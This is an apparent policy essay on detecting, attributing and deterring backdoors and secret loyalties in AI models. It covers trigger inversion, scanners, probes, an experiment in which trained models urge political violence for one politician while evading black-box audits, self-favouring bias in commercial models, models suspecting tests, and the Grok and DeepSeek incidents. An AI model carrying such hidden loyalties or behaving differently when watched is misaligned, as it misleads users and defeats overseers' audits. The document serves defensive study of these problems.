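A provider without cryptographers on its staff would probably plant a cruder backdoor, and auditors can find some crude backdoors. The longest public effort to find them was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is quick and works best on small models when the auditor has clean ones for comparison, but it is much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computing, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests.

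A method that worked on one type of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another, such as language processing. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem because the number of possible inputs is vast and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that arise in honest training when a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as that cows always stand on grass. An attacker can exploit some of these just like planted triggers. Finding one can therefore reveal a real danger, but it may also expose an honest provider to an accusation.

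In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models. It relies on three regularities in backdoored models: they give unusual attention to the trigger, they tend to reproduce pieces of the data used to plant the backdoor, and they often respond to incomplete versions of the trigger. The scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them as possible triggers. The user does not need to know anything about the backdoor in advance. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and reported that it was effective and rarely raised false alarms.

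The scanner's main limitation is that it needs the model's files, so customers of an online service cannot use it. It works best when a trigger always produces the same response. Triggers that lead to varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested on an insecure-code task. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

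*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise that a backdoored model will leak its trigger. The model in the test had a backdoor that responded to users who seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. When it generated 512 pieces of text without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The experiment tried only the scanner's sampling step, and the trigger was hard for the scanner to find because it was a theme instead of a fixed phrase, but a provider could choose a trigger that is just as hard to find.

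White-box methods can also monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In controlled experiments, when given one case where a backdoored model was about to misbehave and one normal case, both chosen at random, probes rated the first as more suspicious over 99% of the time. Some probes worked without knowledge of the trigger, although they may fail on other model families or on a backdoor that someone has trained to evade them. A customer who ran such a probe on every input would have a new chance to detect the backdoor each time somebody used it, whereas an inspection before purchase gives only one chance. With an online service, the provider itself would have to run the probe.

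### Auditing for a secret loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* provides the most detailed measurements for secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available language model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each version to encourage extreme action, such as political violence, when the user already held extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician. Each model did this in about 70% of new conversations that met these conditions, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

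The auditors' knowledge varied across five levels. At the first level, they knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the second, that models can have secret loyalties. At the third, they also knew what activated the loyalty. At the fourth, they knew which politician it served but not what activated it, and at the fifth, they knew both. They tried five techniques based on handwritten prompts, including asking direct questions and supplying the first words of the model's answer, and collected 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level. They also used Petri, an AI agent that conducts audits.

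At the first three levels, none of the handwritten prompts revealed the loyalty in any model, and Petri's audits never set it off. When the auditors knew who the politician was, direct questions worked best, exposing the loyalty in 10% of answers from the smallest and largest models and 17% from the middle one. Lamerton and Roger also trained 7-billion-parameter models in which the harmful examples made up a smaller share of the training data. No technique succeeded in more than about 3% of those models' answers.

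These percentages are per answer, and an audit collects many answers. An auditor who knew which politician was involved and put 30 direct questions to the middle-sized model would have seen about five incriminating answers. Larger audits might find something at the lower levels too, because a technique that fails 30 times out of 30 could still have a success rate of up to about 10%. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that their samples were small, and they did not try white-box methods, which they think might succeed where theirs failed.

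At the fifth level, where the auditor had full knowledge, Petri triggered the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits of the three main models. But it also drew loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits of the original, untampered version of the smallest model. Pushing a model hard towards a particular kind of bad answer may produce that answer even if the model is untampered, so an auditor needs an untampered model for comparison.

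### Small biases across many answers

A model's loyalty may be too slight to notice in any one conversation. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models play down controversies about the companies that made them. They asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, wording the question in 25 ways. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was.

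Some models give more favourable answers than others whatever the subject, and some stories are worse than others, so comparing raw scores would mislead. Finke and Casper therefore modelled each score as the sum of an overall average and separate effects for the model, the story, the judge and the wording of the question. They added a term, *θ*, for how much more favourably a company's models treat stories about that company. *θ* is 0 if there is no favouritism, and would be 1 if models gave entirely favourable answers about their own maker and entirely unfavourable ones about everyone else.

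| Company | Estimated favouritism (*θ*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The evidence of favouritism is very strong for the first four companies and absent for the other three. Finke and Casper stress that users could not detect an effect this small in normal use. Two researchers with only black-box access could detect it because they knew which principal to test for and could ask many questions.

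The results do not establish that anyone planted the bias. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, or caused the bias by accident, perhaps by including its employees' writing in the training data. The models might also have developed the bias on their own. At all four companies whose models had a measurable bias, the newest model showed the least. That may be a real improvement, but newer models may also be better at recognising tests. In at least 23 answers, two of Anthropic's models expressed some suspicion that they were being tested, for instance by suggesting that the user had invented the story to see how they would react. If models behave better when they suspect a test, audits will underestimate their bias.

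### Short lists, rival models and traces

Some people who study secret loyalties are more hopeful about detection than these experiments might suggest. They argue, among other things, that there are few people or organisations to whom a model might plausibly be loyal. Rulers of hostile states, senior officials at home and the heads of AI companies make up perhaps 25 names, and adding every insider with access to training might bring the list to between 500 and 2,000. Auditors can test for loyalty to each in turn.

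The experiments partly support this. Auditors could detect Lamerton and Roger's models only once they knew the principal. In another test, the auditors knew the activating condition and tried five politicians' names on the 7-billion-parameter model. The loyalty appeared in 18% of answers for the right politician and in 4% to 8% for the others, so comparing results across names can point to the principal.

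Auditors would usually have to guess the activating condition as well, which multiplies the work. If they considered 25 principals and 40 possible conditions, they would have 1,000 combinations to test. At 20 Petri audits per combination, the number Lamerton and Roger used, that would take 20,000 audits. With 2,000 principals, it would take 1.6 million. Even if only 1% of combinations raised a false alarm, the search over 25 principals would produce about ten false suspects. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical and suggest starting with the likeliest candidates.

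The short list also depends on the principal wanting political power. A purchasing assistant could favour any vendor that pays for it, although a customer that uses it only to buy printers would only need to test for favouritism towards printer makers. A list of principals doesn't help with a backdoor like Snoogle's, because the classifier will approve anyone who has bought the right digits.

The hopeful camp also proposes using models from rival companies to check one another. Someone who has corrupted one company's model has probably not corrupted its competitors' models too, so the corrupted model's answers should differ from the rest. Finke and Casper detected each company's bias by comparing its models with those of its rivals, which fits this idea. The check fails if one actor has penetrated several companies, or if one company gets so far ahead that no rival's model can judge its model's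 work.

Comparison before purchase will also miss a backdoor that is inactive at the time, so the customer would have to keep comparing models in use. Suppose the bank sends 100,000 applications through both Snoogle's classifier and a competitor's, and 50 of them contain Snoogle's trigger. Classifiers without backdoors also disagree, say on 3% of applications, so the bank would have to sort through about 3,000 innocent disagreements to find the 50 caused by the backdoor. A clerk who resubmitted the disputed applications with the sums rounded might soon notice a pattern, but nobody would try this if they put the disagreements down to differences between the two products.

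Hidden behaviour can also be found through traces in training data and logs. Lamerton and Roger had a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each of their training sets were. In the set where one example in eight was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were harmful. The figure was three of five where one example in 16 was harmful, and one of three where one in 32 was. The model gave the highest rating to fewer than half of the harmful examples expected in such samples, but finding a single one is enough to justify an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might craft data that escapes this kind of monitoring.

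Logs of staff activity may also become more revealing if employees rely on AI systems to do research. An employee who wants to plant a hidden loyalty in a model may then have to describe the plan in plain language to one of those systems, and the company can keep a record of the request.

Such records can catch a rogue engineer, but they are much less useful against managers, who can switch off the monitoring or keep outsiders from seeing the results. Some backdoors also leave no trace in the training data. In the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the provider uses exactly the data and training method that the customer specified, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Proofs of correct training could expose the fraud only if they also covered those numbers.

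Whoever plants a loyalty in a model will want to check that it worked, so some test for it must exist. But that test may require the key or the activating condition, which the auditor lacks.

### Discovery by people

Ordinary users put far more questions to a model than any auditor can. Lamerton and Roger's three main models misfired in 1.5% to 2.5% of conversations that resembled the activating ones. If 10,000 users had such conversations, between 150 and 250 would see the model urge extreme action on the politician's behalf, and some of them would probably complain. The intended targets are less likely to report it, because they already held extreme views that favoured the politician.

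Many different parties expose corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, and the media and industry regulators exposed 13% each. Auditors exposed only 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices securities fraud, exposed 7%.

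Financial rewards made employees more willing to report fraud. American law allows people who report fraud against the government to sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But of the employees identified by name, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities changed significantly after speaking up.

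In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They compared former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, with other companies. The collapse brought Andersen's former clients unusually close scrutiny, which exposed frauds that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

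A detection probability of one third would be more than enough to deter Snoogle. With the original figures for proof and punishment, the expected penalty would be ⅓ × 0.5 × $400m, or about $67m, compared with a gain of $20m. But the estimate is for large listed companies, which investors and journalists watch closely. False accounts also tend to be discovered when the money runs out, whereas a backdoor can stay unused indefinitely. For a small provider with a well-hidden backdoor, one third is probably too high.

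The chance that hidden behaviour is found depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each accomplice has a 3% chance of reporting the scheme in any year. With ten accomplices, the chance that at least one reports it within three years is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. With two, it is about 17%. An engineer acting alone has no accomplice who could report the scheme. If AI systems take over more of the work of training models, a provider will need fewer people to plant hidden behaviour, so a report from an accomplice will become less likely.

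Legal protection for AI staff who report wrongdoing has grown but is still incomplete. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most computationally demanding models to retaliate against employees who report dangers. It protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they have reason to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn in damage. The largest developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. The European Union's AI Act extends general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it.

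If Snoogle were in California, the state's new law would not help an engineer who discovered the loan backdoor, because Snoogle trains small classifiers and the bank's losses are far below $1bn. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected crime to the authorities. A reward is less likely. In large cases, the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, but only for breaches of securities law. Another scheme rewards people who report fraud, but only when the government was the victim. An engineer who reported a private bank's supplier could be ineligible for both rewards.

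## Proving who planted it and that it was deliberate

Suppose the bank discovers that some applicants get loans only because they changed the last digits of the sum they asked for. Snoogle's managers may have ordered a backdoor, or an engineer may have planted one without telling them. Somebody outside the firm may have poisoned the training data. Ordinary training may also have produced, without anyone intending it, a classifier that makes mistakes when an application changes slightly. The bank has the same bad loans in every case, so it cannot tell from the loans alone whom to blame.

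In the basic condition for deterrence, *q* is the chance that investigators can prove the provider planted a behaviour once someone has found it. They have to rule out an accident and then tie the act to the provider. If they manage each step 70% of the time, *q* is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, close to the one half assumed for Snoogle. Perfect evidence of intent would raise *q* only to 0.7, because they would still have to prove that the provider did it. Criminal courts also require stronger proof than civil ones.

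### Deniable backdoors

Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors* (2018), classify suspicious features of ordinary software by how clearly they reveal intent. The classification depends mainly on how the program gets from the trigger to the forbidden action. If a programmer wrote that step into the code, the backdoor is intentional. One D-Link router let any browser past its login page if it identified itself with a certain string of characters. Read backwards, the string includes the words "edit by 04882 joel backdoor", which someone must have written deliberately.

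Other programs reach the forbidden action only through what looks like a bug, such as a missing length check that lets a long input overwrite nearby memory. Such a flaw looks the same technically whether or not it was deliberate. Thomas and Francillon call it a deniable backdoor if there are non-technical reasons to suspect intent, and an accidental vulnerability if there are none.

They examined eleven real backdoors, found that none was deniable, and concluded that whoever built them should be held accountable. This offers limited reassurance, because a successful deniable backdoor would appear in public records as an ordinary bug, leaving mostly blatant ones on any list of known backdoors. Researchers have shown that deniable backdoors are feasible. Thomas and Francillon describe a modified version of Nginx, a popular web server, whose trigger relied on variables that the program had failed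 to set, a common programming mistake.

Most hidden behaviour in AI models would be deniable in this sense, because training spreads what a model learns across its weights, so an investigator has no line of code to point to. Snoogle's white-box backdoor would certainly be deniable. The black-box version is an exception, since an auditor who reads the code may notice the added machinery. Written instructions are easier to judge. Many providers give a model a system prompt, which is text it receives before the user's question, and an instruction there to favour somebody would be as explicit as the string in the router.

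### Grok and DeepSeek

When users noticed that Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's opinions, the obvious place to look for an explanation was the system prompt. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, told the model to answer in one word which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Its visible reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

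Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that the behaviour was unintended and came from Grok's reasoning about who owned xAI. xAI had already changed the prompt when it gave much the same explanation four days after his post. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025), xAI wrote in the new prompt that adopting Musk's views was not the desired policy and that a fix to the model itself was coming.

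The evidence favours xAI's account. Someone building a secret loyalty would be unlikely to let the model show its searches to every user. But the prompt rules out only a written instruction to defer to Musk. xAI could also have rewarded deference to him during training, and outsiders could not rule this out because they had no training records.

An incident two months earlier raised the opposite problem, because the act was plainly deliberate but the person responsible was unknown. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt had made Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company also said the change had circumvented its code review (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). It did not identify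 the employee (CNN, *A rogue employee was behind Grok’s unprompted white genocide mentions*) or say what had happened to the staff involved (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

xAI may well have told the truth, but a company whose managers had ordered the change could have told the same story. The logs that would settle the matter belonged to xAI. As The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out, the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Two such changes in three months suggest weak controls, whoever made them. xAI has since published Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders spot a suspicious instruction but doesn't tell them who wrote it.

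The security company CrowdStrike reported a subtler case in November 2025. It tested DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on programming tasks. The share of code with security weaknesses rose from 19% when the request mentioned nothing politically sensitive to 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in about 45% of tests, often after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

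CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, although a saboteur might want a model that writes worse code for the Chinese government's opponents. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to comply might have led it to associate certain names with bad things, which affected its code. An increase of eight percentage points would also be a crude way to sabotage code, because most of the code for Tibet had no such flaw. Still, a deniable backdoor would look much like this, and testing the finished model cannot show what DeepSeek intended.

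### How incriminating a secret loyalty would be

Some researchers think a secret loyalty would be almost the most incriminating tendency a model could have, but perhaps still not incriminating enough to justify a significant penalty. This is because models might acquire loyalties by accident. A model that knows who made it could easily settle on serving its maker. Training might happen to reward advancing the chief executive's interests. Loyalty to one's creator is also common among the people and fictional characters in the training data.

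How suspicious a model's loyalty is depends on whom it serves and how well it is hidden. Loyalty to a famous person who appears throughout the training data is little evidence that anyone planted it. Loyalty to an obscure employee is odder, but language models have many strange quirks, so it might justify investigating the model further and not the employee. A loyalty that seems designed to escape notice is much more suspicious. The employee might claim to have built a disloyal model for research and accidentally let its conversations leak into the training data, but an investigation would probably discredit this excuse.

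How a loyalty behaves can greatly change the chance that somebody planted it, as these invented figures illustrate. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a planted loyalty to its maker's chief executive, and ten in 1,000 develop one by accident. If an auditor finds such a loyalty, the chance that somebody planted it is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%. Now suppose the loyalty appears only after a password and vanishes during audits. If 100 models in 100,000 have a planted loyalty of this kind and only one in 100,000 develops one by accident, the chance is 100 ÷ (100 + 1), or about 99%.

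Elaborately concealing a planted loyalty makes discovery less likely, but the concealment is strong evidence of intent if anyone finds it. A crude bias towards the company's own chief executive is easier to find, but also easier to explain away as an accident. As long as accidental loyalties are common, a provider can more plausibly claim that a planted one was accidental too.

### XZ Utils and Newag

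Investigators can be certain that a backdoor was deliberate and still have nobody to punish. XZ Utils is a free compression program included in most versions of Linux. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test system were using too much processing power. He traced the problem to a backdoor in XZ Utils that allowed anyone with a particular private key to run commands on an affected machine. The backdoor was clearly deliberate, because its code was hidden in compressed files and extracted by a script that was in the packaged release but not in the project's public code repository.

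The code came from a contributor called "Jia Tan", who had spent more than two years gaining the project's trust. Several other accounts, probably run by the same people, had pressed the original maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. None of them had a visible history elsewhere in software development. One security researcher thought the operation resembled the work of a group linked to Russian foreign intelligence, while others would say only that the culprit had considerable resources. GitHub, which hosted the project, also suspended Collin's account, though he had not planted the code, and restored it a few days later.

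For "Jia Tan", *q* and the expected penalty have both been zero so far. A company that sells AI models cannot vanish so easily, because it has an address, owners and a bank account. But the same method would work on its staff, and a guilty provider could cite the "Jia Tan" case to blame an infiltrator.

The accused in the next case is Newag, a well-known Polish manufacturer of Impuls passenger trains, which denies everything. Several Impuls trains would not start after maintenance at independent repair yards. One yard, SPS, hired members of a hacking group called Dragon Sector to find out why. *Newag admits* (Woźniak, 2024) reports that they found software locks that seemed designed to disable trains serviced by Newag's competitors. Some locks depended on whether the train's satellite position was inside areas that covered independent yards. One train, which a competitor was scheduled to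 maintain in November 2021, locked itself from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January. Poland's computer emergency response team considered the findings credible.

In its statement *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is the Polish railway safe?", 2025), Newag says it never introduced anything intended to cause breakdowns or to stop competitors from servicing its trains. It blames SPS for taking on the work without the necessary software licence and argues that unauthorised tampering can cause faults. Newag also says it had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage the reputation for reliability that it relies on to sell new trains.

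An accused firm may use the deterrence argument as evidence of innocence, claiming that it had too much to lose to have planted the behaviour. This argument has some force, but a firm may still cheat to benefit a small part of its business, especially if it does not expect to be caught. If courts gave the argument much weight, the established companies that are supposed to be easiest to deter would become the hardest to convict.

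Newag's explanations have also shifted. In April 2024 its spokesman told Woźniak that the source code contained no locking function, and passed on a theory that the hackers had altered the software and sent the trains "crazy". But in its lawsuit against SPS and the hackers, Newag says they installed no modified software. That helped its legal case, because an EU court had ruled that the lawful purchaser of a program may take it apart to correct errors, and Newag argued that nobody had corrected any. It demanded almost six million złoty (about €1.4m) for copyright infringement.

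The locks are strong evidence of intent, because an accidental fault would be unlikely to be specific to competitors' yards. They do not show who wrote or approved them. Prosecutors opened their own investigation. Meanwhile, the lawsuit could discourage others from looking. An independent researcher who finds a backdoor in a commercial model may risk years in court, and that risk lowers the detection probability as well as *q*.

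### Suspects who shelter one another

Doubt about the culprit lowers each suspect's expected penalty. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) show in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* that it also makes suspects' decisions depend on one another. They had cyberattacks in mind, but the defender in their model could be a regulator, and the potential attackers could be a provider, its employees and its data suppliers.

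At most one attacker gets an opportunity, and chooses whether to use it. The defender then sees an imperfect signal. It may miss a real attack, blame the wrong attacker or raise a false alarm when nothing has happened. Punishing attacker *i* is worth *yᵢ* to the defender if *i* is guilty and *yᵢ* − 1 if *i* is innocent. If the defender puts the chance of guilt at *βᵢ*, it expects to gain *yᵢ* − (1 − *βᵢ*), so it punishes when

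*βᵢ* > 1 − *yᵢ*.

An attacker gains *xᵢ* from attacking and loses 1 if punished. It attacks when *xᵢ* is greater than the resulting increase in its chance of punishment. This is the earlier condition for deterring a provider when courts sometimes punish the innocent, except that the chance of punishment now depends on how suspicious everyone else looks.

Suppose either Snoogle or a company that supplied its training data planted a backdoor in the bank's classifier. Before considering the evidence, each had a 2% chance of planting one. The evidence is twice as likely to arise if Snoogle did it, so Snoogle is twice as likely as the supplier to be guilty, which gives it a 67% chance of guilt. A court that requires more than 50% would punish it. Now suppose the supplier is known to be reckless and had a 6% chance. With the same evidence, the odds that Snoogle did it rather than the supplier become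 2 × 2 to 6, so Snoogle's chance of guilt falls to 40% and the court would not punish it.

Snoogle can foresee this, so it has less reason to stay honest. When one suspect becomes more aggressive, suspicion of the others falls, so a hostile intelligence service that everyone suspects could provide cover for a dishonest provider. This effect is limited because suspicion depends on relative aggression. If Snoogle's own chance of planting a backdoor rose to 4%, its chance of guilt would return to 57%. Baliga and colleagues prove that the process settles at a single equilibrium instead of escalating indefinitely.

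Better detection does not always strengthen deterrence. Suppose the bank's investigators have ten cases in which the evidence points to Snoogle, and Snoogle is guilty in eight. A new scanner finds ten more cases that look identical, but a data supplier planted nine of them. Snoogle is now guilty in nine of the 20 cases, or 45%, so a court that requires a probability of guilt above 50% can no longer punish it in any of them. Better detection reliably strengthens deterrence if it also identifies the culprit, or if the chance of identifying the culprit does not depend on how the attack was detected.

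Seeking more certainty about who planted a backdoor can also weaken deterrence. Suppose 100 backdoors all seem to be Snoogle's, but it planted only 70 of them. A court that punishes when guilt is more likely than not would punish Snoogle for all 100. A further test might then divide them into 50 of which Snoogle planted 48, and 50 of which it planted 22. Snoogle's guilt is now less likely than not for each backdoor in the second group, so it would escape punishment for the 22 it planted there. Fairness may well justify the test despite this.

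Reducing false alarms, by contrast, always strengthens deterrence in the model. This suggests that research on preventing accidental loyalties in AI would also help deter deliberate ones, because a guilty provider would have fewer innocent explanations to offer.

Attackers can also try to frame one another. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence routed its attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. Baliga and colleagues' model of deterrence predicts that attackers will imitate those who are already suspect and whose attacks are easy to attribute. Someone who poisoned an AI model's training data might therefore make it favour its maker's chief executive, so that people suspect the maker. Defenders do better by committing to a punishment policy in advance, but not by simply promising to punish more after every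 signal. Baliga and colleagues would direct the extra punishment at attackers who are easy to identify and likely to respond to it, who may not be the most aggressive. Established AI providers may fit that description better than spies.

### Records, disclosure and certificates

The finished model contains little evidence of intent, so most of the useful evidence is in the provider's records. Thomas and Francillon point out that a software project's change history can show exactly when a backdoor was added and from whose account, as it did after a failed attempt to backdoor Linux in 2003. But an account name is useful only if it belongs to an identifiable person, as the XZ Utils case shows.

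A provider could keep the equivalent records for a model: the training data and who supplied each part, copies of the weights at several stages, the random numbers used in training, and the results of internal tests. If investigators suspected one batch of data, they could repeat part of the training with and without it to see whether it caused the behaviour. To prove intent, they might look for a test of the trigger, because honest staff would have no reason to test whether adding £13 to a loan request changes the answer. Snoogle's secret key would be stronger evidence, especially if investigators found it on a manager's computer.

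Courts can order companies to hand over such records. In xAI's case, access logs might show who changed the prompt and on whose instructions. In Newag's case, an expert could compare the company's source code with the software on the trains, and the change history might show when the locks appeared. Disclosure works only if the records exist, and a company that fears liability has a reason not to keep them. Courts can penalise the destruction of evidence needed for a lawsuit, but this does little about logs a provider never made. With the white-box backdoor, investigators would still have to rely on messages, witnesses or the key.

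Cryptographers have tried to design protocols that produce proof of cheating as it happens. Under Aumann and Lindell's protocols for joint computation, a participant who catches another cheating cannot convince anyone else, because the accuser could have forged the record of their exchange. Asharov and Orlandi observe in *Calling out Cheaters* (2012) that this matters most when a citizen accuses a powerful company. Their protocol gives the honest party a certificate of the cheating that anyone can check. Nobody can forge a certificate against an innocent party, and publishing one does not reveal the honest party's private data.

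Each participant first registers a public key, which others can use to verify its digital signatures. In Asharov and Orlandi's protocol, the party being checked signs answers to every possible check in advance. The examiner receives the answer to one check, and the other party never learns which, so it cannot wait to see whether a check will expose it and then stop responding. Signing every message would not prevent this on its own. If the answer is wrong, the signature proves who gave it. The protocol takes almost the same amount of computation as the version without certificates.

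Public proof means that a lower chance of detection is enough to deter. With *G*, *S* and *ε* as before, cheating is worth (1 − *ε*)*G* − *εS*, because a cheat who is caught gains nothing. Honesty pays when

*ε* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *S*).

Suppose Snoogle would again gain $20m. If the bank alone learned the truth, Snoogle might lose a contract worth $20m, and deterrence would require *ε* to exceed 20 ÷ (20 + 20), or 0.5. If the bank could convince everyone and Snoogle lost $380m, *ε* would only have to exceed 20 ÷ (20 + 380), or 0.05.

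These certificates prove only that somebody broke the rules of an exact procedure, so they are not yet a remedy for hidden behaviour in AI models. If a provider signed a record of its data and training steps, a customer might be able to prove that the delivered model did not match it. But a provider that followed the procedure on poisoned data would have broken no rule. Even a valid certificate would identify only the holder of the signing key, so Snoogle could still say that an engineer had used the key without permission.

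## What the law can do to a provider that is caught

Once the bank can show a court that Snoogle planted the loan backdoor, prosecutors, regulators, the bank and perhaps some loan applicants could each act against Snoogle under different laws. Legislators wrote most of these laws to deal with hackers, swindlers and dangerous goods, so it is often unclear whether they cover a dishonest AI model.

### Computer crime and fraud

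The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by knowingly sending someone a program. Damage includes impairing the integrity of data or a program. A first offence that causes at least $5,000 of losses within a year carries up to ten years in prison. Only government prosecutors can bring charges, and they must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. Victims can sue under the Act for their own losses, but not over the negligent design of software, so a provider that passed its backdoor off as a mistake would defeat the claim.

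Hidden code that wipes a customer's files clearly falls under the Act. Snoogle's classifier is a harder case, because the bank installed it willingly and it runs as Snoogle built it. Prosecutors would probably prefer to charge Snoogle with wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a bank. A court can also fine the offender up to twice the gain or twice the loss, whichever is larger. On the earlier figures, Snoogle gains $20m and its bad loans cost other people $60m, so the fine could reach $120m.

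Wire fraud law may cover a backdoor even if nobody has used it. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that a contractor who lies to win a contract can be guilty of wire fraud even if he does not mean to cause the customer a financial loss. A provider that sold a working model but lied about what was in it might be guilty for the same reason.

British law can also punish Snoogle for what it does before any borrower asks for £20,013. Under the Fraud Act 2006, it is an offence to make or supply an article, including a program or electronic data, knowing that it is designed for use in fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

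Since September 2025, a large company in Britain also commits an offence if an employee commits fraud intending to benefit the company and the company had no reasonable procedures to prevent it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any manager knew, and there is no upper limit on the fine. Snoogle therefore could not clear itself merely by blaming a rogue engineer who had been trying to raise its profits. The offence would not apply if the engineer had been working secretly for a foreign government, because he would not have meant Snoogle to benefit.

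American prosecutors have already won a conviction over hidden code with a trigger. Davis Lu was a programmer at an Ohio company that reduced his responsibilities in 2018. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, he wrote code that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account, and named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". The code was triggered on 9 September 2019, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands of users around the world. A jury convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers. In August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and left the amount of compensation to be decided later.

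This case was unusually easy to prove. The code contained Lu's initials and was tied to his account, and he had searched the internet for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly. The victim was his employer, which owned the evidence and wanted him caught. Even so, almost six years passed between the lockout and the sentence.

In a Chinese case, the suppliers themselves were responsible. Between December 2018 and October 2019, a subsidiary of the phone maker Gionee and a partner company used updates to a lock-screen app to put malicious code on more than 20 million Gionee phones. The code secretly opened other apps, earning the two companies about 27.85m yuan (over $4m). In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province convicted four people of illegally controlling computer systems, sentenced them to between three and three and a half years in prison, and fined them 200,000 yuan each. The subsidiary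 was reportedly fined 400,000 yuan, or 1.4% of the scheme's revenue. A company would still profit even if it were certain to pay such a fine, so any deterrence had to come from the prison terms. Gionee itself had little left to lose, having entered bankruptcy proceedings in December 2018.

China also has a rule specifically for suppliers. Its Cybersecurity Law prohibits providers of network products and services from installing malicious programs, and regulators can fine them without a criminal trial. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised the largest fines under the law to 10m yuan (about $1.4m). That is more than Gionee's subsidiary paid, but it is a small sum for a major AI company.

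### Contracts and their liability caps

If the classifier falls short of what Snoogle promised in the contract, the bank can sue for its losses without waiting for a prosecutor or proving that anyone meant to cheat. But software suppliers usually cap their liability, often at the fees the customer paid in the previous year. If the bank lost $50m and had paid Snoogle $3m that year, it could recover at most 6% of its loss under such a cap.

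Courts generally refuse to let a company rely on a contractual cap on damages when it has committed fraud. In 2000 the British broadcaster BSkyB hired EDS, an IT company, to build a customer-service system under a contract that capped damages at £30m. An English court found in 2010 that an EDS executive had lied about how quickly the company could finish the work. The cap did not apply to damages for that lie, and EDS's owner later settled for £318m. California's Supreme Court similarly ruled in 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, though a cap can still apply when a company has only broken its promises under the contract, even deliberately.

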